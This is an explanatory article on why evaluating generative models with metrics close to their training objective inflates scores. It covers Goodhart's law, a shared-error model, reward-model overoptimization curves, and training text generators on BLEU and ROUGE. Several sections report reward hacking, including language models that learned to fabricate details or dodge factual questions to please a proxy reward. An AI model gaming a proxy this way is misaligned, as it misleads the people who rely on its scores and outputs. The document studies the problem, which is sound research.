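# Why evaluating generative models with a metric close to the training objective risks training against the metric

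## Training losses, benchmark metrics and the goals they stand for

Generative models are programs that learn from examples to produce text, images, sound or video. Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce a training loss, then compare it with other models on an evaluation metric. Neither the loss nor the metric is what people want from the model, such as a translation they can rely on. When both depart from real quality in the same way, training can raise the score by exploiting the error they share. This problem, called training against the metric, makes a high score weak evidence that the model is good.

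### What a generative model learns

A generative model represents a probability distribution, q, over possible outputs. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to move q closer to p, the distribution of real examples. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) describes the classical method, maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that give the real examples the highest probability. Language models learn this way. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word.

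*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes the training of a generative adversarial network (GAN) as a game between two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into synthetic images, and the discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. The generator improves by producing images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. Its loss therefore has no fixed formula, because it comes from the discriminator, which changes throughout training.

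A finished generative model is harder to score than a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into known categories. A classifier has an obvious score, the share of new inputs it gets wrong. Generative models have open-ended outputs, and *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is unclear which metrics are appropriate for them and whether a finite sample is enough to estimate those metrics.

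### The final task and its stand-ins

The final task is what people ultimately want the model to do. In *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling*, Huang, Berard and colleagues (2017) describe how researchers turn this usually vague task into an exact quantity that a computer can calculate. They call the process complex and rarely perfect.

In machine translation, the goal is to produce translations that readers find accurate and natural. Asking readers is slow and expensive. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) estimated that even a simple manual evaluation of summaries, on the scale of one large research competition, would take more than 3,000 hours of work. Developers therefore use an evaluation metric, a formula or model that scores a finished system. The traditional metric for translation is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a human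 translation, called the reference.

BLEU is awkward to train on directly. Its counts change in jumps, whereas the usual training methods need a quantity that responds smoothly to small changes in the parameters. As Huang and colleagues explain, the usual practice in such cases is to minimise a surrogate loss with more convenient mathematical properties. A translation model typically has the next-word loss described above, computed on the reference translation. (Some training methods maximise a reward instead, which is a loss with the sign reversed.)

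The training loss is a proxy for BLEU, which is itself a proxy for a reader's judgment. Either proxy can fail. A model may give high probability to the reference translator's words and still write badly when it generates a whole sentence by itself, and an excellent translation may get a low BLEU score because it shares few words with the reference.

### Scores for text

BLEU is a measure of precision. For each length n from one word to four, let pₙ be the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, counting no sequence more often than the reference contains it. Then

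BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B is a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference.

ROUGE, a family of scores that researchers use to evaluate summaries, is based mainly on recall. ROUGE-N is the number of n-word sequences that the summary shares with the reference, divided by the number of n-word sequences in the reference. In an example from Lin, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates get a ROUGE-2 score of 1/3, because each shares only "the gunman" out of the reference's three two-word sequences, even though the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest series of shared words in the same order, gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5.

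A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict human quality ratings. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) introduced *COMET*, a widely used learned metric for translation. Its inputs are the source sentence, the system's output and a reference translation. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that COMET's training ratings came from past rounds of WMT, a yearly series of translation competitions. Some of these ratings are scores on a continuous scale, while others come from annotators who classify and weigh individual errors. Other learned metrics include BLEURT and MetricX. A learned metric that needs no reference translation is called a quality-estimation model, and developers can run one on any text, including text they are considering training on.

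### Distances between distributions, and critics

Generated images have no reference image to match, so image metrics usually compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. They build on the idea of a divergence, a function D(p, q) that is zero when two distributions are the same and positive when they differ. If p is the distribution of real examples and q is the model's distribution, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over real examples x. With enough data, maximum likelihood amounts to minimising this divergence.

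The Fréchet distance (FD) uses a feature extractor, a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. The evaluator computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features for the real set (r) and the generated set (g). The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The distance is then

FD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(Σᵣ^½ Σ_g Σᵣ^½)^½),

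where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature the formula shrinks to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on that feature, and the generated ones have mean 4 and standard deviation 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Two sets that agree in mean and covariance get a distance of zero, whatever other differences there are between them.

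Heusel and colleagues introduced the best-known version, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which takes its features from Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. Researchers have since applied the same formula to other features. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) lists versions for the image networks CLIP and DINOv2, for video and for protein structures.

Another way to estimate a divergence is to train a network for the purpose. The earth-mover distance, in the informal definition of *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), is the lowest cost of moving probability mass about until one distribution becomes the other, where cost is mass times distance moved. Nobody can compute it directly for images. A theorem, however, gives it a second form:

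W(p, q) = max over f of [average of f on real samples − average of f on generated samples],

where f ranges over all functions that change no faster than their inputs do. Arjovsky and colleagues let a neural network play the part of f and called it a critic. As *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017) puts it, training pushes the critic towards high values on real samples and low values on generated ones, and the gap between the two averages then approximates the distance, up to a scaling factor.

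More loosely, a critic is any network trained to tell real samples from generated ones. It can help train a generator, as a GAN's discriminator does, or score one, as in a neural network divergence. To compute this divergence, the evaluator trains a new critic on real samples and samples from a finished generator, then reports how well the critic separates them. The result depends on the kind of network the evaluator chooses, since a critic can only detect differences that its architecture can represent. Huang and colleagues consider this an advantage. A convolutional network, for example, can detect blur while largely ignoring small distortions that people would not notice.

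### Evaluating models and defining benchmarks

The phrase "training against the metric" comes from *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2019). Much of the paper's argument depends on a distinction between evaluating models and defining a benchmark. Evaluation applies a metric to existing models that developers chose without regard to it. Someone who defines a benchmark publishes a metric with fixed data and rules, and must assume that developers will build their next models with that metric in mind.

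A metric can be adequate for ranking existing systems but a poor target for developing new ones. Suppose developers built ten translation systems without trying to score well on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. BLEU may rank these systems sensibly, because systems that share more words with the reference tend to be better. Once developers aim for a high BLEU score, they have a reason to look for anything that raises the overlap, and some of what they find will have nothing to do with accuracy. For this reason, Gulrajani and colleagues say that agreement with human judgement on existing models is not enough for a benchmark. They also require an objective procedure that specifies which methods are off limits, and they say that improving the score should require insights that are likely to help with the final task.

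In practice, researchers use many metrics both to evaluate models and to guide their development. Lee and Kim write that the Fréchet distance defines progress as well as measuring it, because researchers choose the architectures, sampling methods and settings that lower it.

### The 2019 statement of the worry

Gulrajani and colleagues proposed neural network divergences as benchmark metrics and listed this risk among the drawbacks. A critic trained for evaluation closely resembles a GAN's discriminator, so the metric might unfairly favour GANs whose discriminators had a similar architecture. More generally, they warned against training on a loss that is "too similar" to the benchmark's metric when that metric misses something the final task requires. They compared this to language processing, where systems trained directly on BLEU or ROUGE tend to score higher on those metrics without necessarily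 getting better ratings from people.

If a metric measured the final task perfectly, training on it would be the best thing a developer could do. Similarity between the metric and the training objective does harm only where the metric has an error that training can exploit.

Gulrajani and colleagues credited the specific worry about critics to two earlier papers, but neither states it quite as strongly. Arjovsky and colleagues declined to offer their critic's loss as a way to evaluate models on the narrower ground that its scale depends on the critic's architecture, which makes it hard to compare models trained with different critics. In *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training*, Im, Ma and colleagues (2018) asked whether such a metric favours models trained on it, and reported that theirs did not. Gulrajani and colleagues cited that result but left open the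 possibility of a broader bias towards GANs in general over models trained by maximum likelihood.

### How a metric can be close to an objective

"Too similar" covers several relationships, some of which are invisible to anyone who only compares the formulas.

- The loss and the metric may be the same formula. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) calls log-likelihood, the log-probability that a model gives to real examples, the de facto standard for both training and evaluation. A developer who trains a system to raise BLEU and then reports BLEU is doing the same thing with a different formula.
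- They may belong to one mathematical family. A GAN's discriminator and an evaluator's critic both look for a function that separates real samples from generated ones, even when they measure the separation differently. Im and colleagues built their metrics by taking four criteria that others had designed for training GANs.
- They may share a feature extractor. If an image generator learns to match real images on Inception features, its loss is close to FID whatever formula it uses for the matching, because neither quantity can register anything that Inception leaves out.
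- They may rest on the same human ratings. A developer can train a translation system on the scores of one learned metric and evaluate it with another that learned from the same WMT judgements. Quirks of those annotators can then end up in both.
- The metric may have no place in the loss at all and still help to build the system, because the developer used it to filter the training data or to choose among finished outputs.

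Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, gave the name "metric interference" to the use of the same or related metrics both to build a system and to evaluate it. An ordinary evaluation computes M(x, h(x), r), where M is the metric, x the source sentence, h(x) the system's translation and r the reference. Under interference, h(x) already depends on M or a related metric M′, which makes the evaluation partly circular.

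They divide the cases by where the metric is used. Interference is direct when the system uses the metric to choose its outputs. In best-of-n selection, the system generates n translations of a sentence and keeps the one with the highest metric score. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a common related method, compares each candidate with the others and keeps the one with the best average score. Neither method changes the model's parameters, and the interference stops if the developer turns the selection off.

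Interference is indirect when the metric shapes the model's parameters. A developer might score ten million sentence pairs with a quality-estimation model and train only on the best of them. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the outputs a metric ranks higher, is also indirect. With both methods, the metric's influence stays in the model, and someone who later downloads and tests the model may not know about that influence. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort evaluation more.

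### Test-set contamination and memorisation

A model can also get a score it does not deserve if its developer trains it on the benchmark's test examples, because it has in effect seen the answers. Gulrajani and colleagues give abuse of a test set as their example of an off-limits method. Testing on held-out data, meaning examples the developer did not use in training, protects against this.

A model can score well through memorisation without access to the test set. An image generator that stores its training photographs and returns them unchanged has learned nothing useful, but its output is realistic and scores very well on many image metrics. Gulrajani and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about this fault, proposed that a useful model should at least beat the stored training set. That is, D(p, q) should be smaller than D(p, training set), where p is the true distribution, q is the model's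 distribution, and D is a divergence sensitive enough to detect the copying.

Training against the metric can occur even when the test data are entirely new and the model copies nothing. A translation system that has learned to choose wording that scores well on BLEU will also choose it for sentences it has never seen, which raises its score on held-out data. New test data can't correct this because the fault is in the metric. The evaluator needs a held-out metric, one that played no part in training, data selection, tuning or the choice of outputs. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) took this approach, choosing translations with one quality-estimation model and scoring them with several other metrics, with human judges added for English to Japanese. However, a held-out metric can still have been trained on much the same ratings as the metric used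 in development.

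## How errors shared by the loss and the metric inflate a score

Two learned metrics trained on much the same ratings will share some but not all of their errors. A small statistical model shows how much this overlap can inflate a score. In the model, every score is true quality plus an error, and the inflation comes from how the error changes when a developer keeps the best-scoring candidate.

### A model of shared error

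Let Q be the true quality of a candidate, which could be one translation of a sentence or one version of a whole system. The developer cannot observe Q and relies on an objective L, written here as a reward so that higher is better. The evaluator uses a metric M. Each is true quality plus an error:

L = Q + e_L and M = Q + e_M.

Suppose Q and the two errors are normally distributed with mean zero, and the errors are independent of Q and have the same variance, var(e). Let r be the correlation between the errors. L and M are the same score if r = 1, and share only Q if r = 0. If an objective and a metric both overrate fluent mistranslations but their errors otherwise differ, r is between 0 and 1.

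The developer picks a candidate because its L is high. For normal variables with mean zero, the expected value of any one of them at a given L is its covariance with L, divided by the variance of L, times L. The variance of L is var(Q) + var(e). The covariance of Q with L is var(Q), since the errors do not depend on quality. The covariance of e_M with L is r·var(e), since e_M is related to L only through e_L. Therefore

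E[Q | L] = var(Q)·L / (var(Q) + var(e)),

E[M − Q | L] = r·var(e)·L / (var(Q) + var(e)).

The second line is the inflation, the amount by which the metric overstates the chosen candidate's quality. A candidate chosen for its high L tends to have a high e_L and, to the extent that the errors are correlated, a high e_M.

Only errors that vary from one output to another matter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The proxy's values are wrong, but it ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does, so using it to choose between them does no harm.

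Suppose all the variances equal 1, and the developer generates 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest L. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. L has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and the winning L averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. On average, half of that is quality and half is error, so the winner's true quality is about 1.77. If r = 1, the winner's average metric score is 3.55, double its true quality. If r = 0.5, the score is 2.66. If r = 0, it is 1.77, which matches the true quality.

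The usual way of validating a metric, comparing it with human ratings of ordinary outputs, would not distinguish these three cases. On unselected candidates, M has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality whatever the value of r.

### A reversed ranking

If a rival has a true quality of 2.2 and its developer never used L, its expected score on the metric is also 2.2, because nothing has selected for errors that raise it. At r = 0.5, the optimised candidate scores 2.66 with a true quality of only 1.77, so the metric wrongly ranks it above the rival. The same error occurs with any such rival whose true quality is between 1.77 and 2.66. At r = 0, the metric ranks the two correctly.

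If both developers had selected equally hard on L, the metric would have overstated both results by about the same amount and still ranked them correctly. The ranking becomes unreliable when an evaluator compares systems produced by different methods. The bias that Gulrajani and colleagues feared, which favours GANs over models trained by maximum likelihood, would arise in such a comparison.

New test data do not remove the inflation. Suppose the candidates are translations, the system picks the best of 100 by L for each source sentence, and the evaluator averages M over a test set. With r = 0.5, the average has a standard error of about 0.10 for 100 test sentences and about 0.01 for 10,000, but it centres on 2.66 in both cases. A larger test set makes the average more precise but leaves it inflated, because the metric's error e_M recurs with every new sentence.

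A system that scored well on 100 sentences by luck would score lower on another 100, but a score inflated by an error in the metric would not drop. A stable score on new data therefore doesn't show that the metric and the objective have separate errors, and only a smaller r reduces the inflation.

### Objectives that agree only in the limit

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* points out that most training methods are consistent, meaning that they find the true distribution if they have unlimited examples and the model can represent it exactly. But real models cannot match real data exactly, so they have to give up some properties of the data to get others right, and the training objective determines which ones.

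The paper shows this with a toy problem. Its authors drew data from a mixture of several Gaussians, which form separate clusters, and fitted a single round Gaussian to them. One Gaussian cannot match several clusters, so any fit is a compromise. They made three fits, each minimising a different measure of the distance between the data distribution p and the model q:

- The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which amounts to maximum likelihood.
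- The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares both distributions with their equal mixture m = (p + q)/2. It is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from m plus half that of q from m. In theory, the original GAN objective is closely related to it.
- The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a function k that is large when two points are close together. Its square is the average k between two real points, plus the average between two generated points, minus twice the average between a real point and a generated one.

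Maximum likelihood produced a wide Gaussian that covered all the clusters but also put a lot of probability in the empty space around them. Minimising JSD or MMD produced a Gaussian that fitted one cluster well and missed the rest. Random starting points led to the same solutions, so the difference came from the objectives, not the search.

Suppose one-dimensional data form two equal clusters, centred on −5 and 5, each with standard deviation 1. One candidate model is the maximum-likelihood normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 26. The other matches the cluster at 5 exactly and ignores the cluster at −5.

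| Model | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, covers both clusters | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Narrow, covers one cluster | 24.3 | 0.22 |

Lower is better on both measures, but they rank the models in opposite orders. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages log(p/q) over real examples, and half of those lie where the narrow model's q is almost zero, so the penalty is very large. JSD limits this penalty because the mixture m is never less than half of p, so log(p/m) can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, even if the model misses a cluster entirely. JSD does penalize the wide model for the many samples it generates where there are no data. *gans and divergence minimization* reports the same one-cluster result for the Kullback–Leibler divergence with p and q exchanged. A model can score well on that measure without covering all the data, as long as every sample it generates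 is realistic.

Each model scores better on the measure that its training minimised, so an evaluator using JSD will prefer the narrow one and an evaluator using log-likelihood will prefer the wide one. Neither result shows which model is more useful, because that depends on the final task. In their note, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge point out that compression needs a model that gives enough probability to every plausible image, whereas for some kinds of image reconstruction a single plausible image may be enough.

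In the shared-error model, e_L includes anything the final task needs that the objective leaves out. A metric from the same mathematical family leaves out mostly the same things, so r is high even if the two share no formula or dataset.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it. The causal and adversarial mechanisms involve someone intervening in the system or working against the person who set the measure, while the other two require only selection.

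The example with 100 candidates shows regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant model this effect with a metric that equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Selecting for the metric also selects for the noise, so the winner is predictably worse than its score. They say no inexact metric can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the effect with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The players will be better than average because height helps, but they will not be the best available.

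Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. This can happen because the metric learned a simplified relationship from ordinary cases, or because the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the second cause with wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. In language models, the problem can arise with answer length. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a model that predicts human preferences may learn that longer is always better, and a system that maximises the predicted preference will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping.

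The worked example has no extremal effect, because the relationship between L and Q is the same at every level of L. A candidate with a higher L always has a higher expected quality, though the expected improvement is smaller than the increase in L. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can in principle correct for it. A developer who knew that quality and error had equal variances would halve L to estimate quality. Ordinary data don't provide a similar correction for extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

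### How the gap grows with optimisation

A developer who generates more candidates selects harder. For large n, the expected highest value among n standard normal draws is close to √(2 log n), which grows without limit but very slowly. With all variances equal to 1, the averages for the winning candidate are:

| Candidates (n) | Objective L (also M if r = 1) | Metric M if r = 0.5 | True quality (also M if r = 0) | Inflation if r = 0.5 |
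|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.63 | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 4.09 | 2.72 | 1.36 |

The inflation grows in proportion to the true gain, so the measured improvement is always 1 + r times the real one. If everyone optimises harder on a benchmark each year, the gap between its scores and true quality will therefore widen, even if quality keeps rising.

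The objective also becomes less useful for telling good candidates apart. The correlation between L and Q is 0.71 over all candidates, but only about 0.30 among the 1% with the highest L. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that under normal distributions this correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly.

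True quality can fall only if at least one of this model's assumptions does not hold, and theorists have focused on two of them.

How much selecting for a high score improves quality depends partly on the shape of the error distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, increasingly strict selection ends with candidates no better than average, because an extremely high score is almost always due to an extreme error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit as selection becomes stricter. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate case in which quality is bounded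 and errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially. Quality then levels off below its maximum.

The other assumption is that the error has nothing to do with quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the two have a covariance c. When L is large, expected quality is then approximately

(var(Q) + c)·L / (var(Q) + var(e) + 2c).

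They concentrate on cases where quality varies more than the error does, which keeps this positive. If the error varies more, c can be lower than −var(Q), which reverses the sign. With var(Q) = 1, var(e) = 4 and c = −1.5, expected quality is −0.25·L, so selection makes the output worse from the start. A reward that mostly measured length would behave like this on a task where short answers were better. Gui and colleagues describe a related danger in which the errors are normally distributed but largest for the worst outputs, so enough selection can leave quality below that of a random choice.

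### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use a reward model's score as the objective when they train a language model on human feedback.

Measuring true quality would have required an enormous number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its score, the "gold" reward, as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. The researchers then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against each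 proxy and recorded both rewards. In the notation above, the proxy reward is L and the gold reward is Q, and evaluating the result with the proxy is the case r = 1.

They optimised in two ways: by best-of-n selection on the proxy reward, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's parameters to raise that reward. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

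KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Choosing the best of 100 samples gives a divergence of 3.6 nats, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10. OpenAI explains in a post on best-of-n that the method suits only small amounts of optimisation, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In tasks such as summarisation, its researchers could typically reach around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

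As optimisation increased, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, and the original model's average gold reward set to zero, these curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constant α reflects how much early optimisation helps, and β reflects how strongly later optimisation works against that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, and its predictions held up.

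Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy and β fell as the proxies grew, so the gold reward reached a higher peak. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the size of the language model being optimised from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the divergence at which the gold reward peaked or the gap between proxy and gold.

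Gao and colleagues interpreted their results with the regressional model, in which L equals quality plus independent normal noise. Under that model the gold reward must always rise with the proxy reward. It did not, so they concluded that another effect was also involved. They attributed the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart, and most of β to extremal Goodhart, as the language model's answers moved away from the kind the proxy was trained on.

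"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measured the true quality of answers with a "gold" reward model, which had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxy reward models used to optimise them. The paper lists the correlation between reward models as one reason why its results might not carry over to real use. If the gold model shared some of the proxies' errors, it would have overstated the quality of the optimised answers, and human judges might have found an earlier or steeper decline in quality.

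### What later work confirmed and revised

Other researchers have found the same rise and fall outside the original experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold reward, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its general shape.

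*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rewards based on rubrics (lists of grading criteria). On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. This peak reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data raised it by less than the one before.

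They also derived a limit on what optimisation can achieve. If gold rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the gain in gold reward is at most

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pN)}),

where K is the permitted divergence, N is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the limit rises with √K, which accounts for the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain no more information about quality, and further optimisation can only exploit the proxy. In the experiments the square-root rule explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to separate. The difference was clearer for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of existing answers,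 not reinforcement learning itself, and their gold reward was again a model.

More importantly, true quality does not always fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The paper describes the eventual decline as inevitable for a broad class of methods, but its theorem allows true quality to rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

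Gui and colleagues make the condition more precise. Rank all of a model's possible answers to a prompt by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let A(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. The expected quality of the best of n is then

V(n) = ∫ A(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) shifts towards u = 1. At n = 64, about half the weight is on the top 1% of answers. Quality can fall as n increases only if A(u) falls somewhere, and V(n) never has more turning points than A(u). A proxy can therefore score well on average accuracy and still fail under best-of-n because of errors confined to its top-scoring answers.

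They looked for such faults in 65 combinations of reward model and task, using tasks with answers that a program can check. This avoids the main weakness of the gold-model experiments, because true quality is whether an answer is correct. In 59 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was better than average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. Only one combination met their strict test for a rise followed by a fall, with correctness peaking at n = 2 and dropping 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others lowered correctness starting at n = 2, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points. With only 32 answers per prompt, the data don't cover larger n, where a fault in the top 1% would matter most.

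One of the three was a 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model. Kwa and colleagues had tested a Starling model of that size and found that its scores for ordinary generated text were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of heavy tails. They warned that light tails guarantee nothing if errors depend on quality, as they probably do in practice. Gui and colleagues' results support this warning, because the spread of the top scores alone poorly predicted which combinations would fail.

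Reinforcement learning need not end in a collapse either. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama language models against proxies from both families, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward, depending on the pairing, had no matching gain in gold reward. The gold reward levelled off and fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty for this, and a looser penalty produced a larger fall in an exploratory run. That fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty works like stopping the training early.

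Under the independent-noise model, this unmatched share stays constant at var(e)/(var(Q) + var(e)). In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, and nearly all of the late gain was error. The language model had learned what its particular proxy overvalued. Neither proxy checked facts. The Qwen proxy rewarded confident detail, and models trained on it invented information about nonexistent people's works, places and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The Llama proxy rewarded the appearance of diligence. Models trained on it left 67% or 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

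Wang and colleagues also tested whether proxies are biased towards language models from their own family. All the proxies had learned from the same comparisons, so any such bias had to have another source, such as shared pretraining. Proxy reward exceeded gold reward by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more when the proxy and the language model came from the same family. This extra gap was present before any optimisation and barely changed as n rose to 256. In a comparison between families, it would add a roughly constant amount to the scores of models from the proxy's family, separate from the inflation that grows with selection.

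## Training text generators on BLEU and ROUGE

The usual evidence that training on a metric can make text worse for readers comes from BLEU and ROUGE, which score translations and summaries by their word overlap with reference texts. From 2015, researchers trained neural text generators directly on these scores, and some also asked people to rate the results. The effect on ratings ranged from a steep drop to a modest improvement, depending largely on what else the training objective included and how good the references were.

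### Scoring whole outputs

Training normally relies on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. BLEU and ROUGE have no useful gradient, because they change only in jumps, when the model picks a different word.

The average score over everything the model might write does change smoothly, because the model's probabilities do. Let x be the input, P(y|x) the probability that the model outputs y, and r(y) the score of y against the reference. The average score is

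J = Σ P(y|x)·r(y), summed over all possible outputs y,

and its gradient is

∇J = average over sampled outputs y of [(r(y) − b)·∇log P(y|x)].

Here b is a baseline, such as the average score of the model's outputs for the same input. The formula needs the gradient of the model's log-probability but not the gradient of the metric. The model generates an output and a program scores it. Training then raises the output's probability if the score is above the baseline and lowers it if the score is below, in proportion to the difference. The baseline leaves the gradient unchanged on average but makes estimates from a few samples less noisy. Methods like this are called policy-gradient methods, and the simplest is REINFORCE.

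Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, give an example with only three possible translations, which score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5 (signs reversed here so that higher is better). A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an average score of 0.50. If that average is the baseline, training raises the probability of the 1.0 translation and lowers that of the 0.3 translation. The 0.5 translation contributes nothing because its score equals the baseline. At probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the average score is 0.83.

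Minimum risk training had long been used in older statistical translation systems, and Shen and colleagues brought it to neural ones, using sentence-level BLEU as the score. A sentence has far too many possible translations to list, so they sampled about 100 for each sentence, added the reference, and averaged the score over that set.

A few weeks earlier, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues had proposed a policy-gradient method in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). They gave two reasons for moving beyond the next-word loss. During training, a model predicts each word from the human-written words before it, but in use it continues from its own words, so its mistakes accumulate. The loss also scores one word at a time, whereas BLEU and ROUGE score the whole text.

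In "Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks", REINFORCE failed when training started from a random model, which had thousands of words to choose from at each step and almost never wrote anything that scored well. The paper's method, MIXER, starts with ordinary next-word training. It then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each text and gradually extends it backwards until it covers the whole text.

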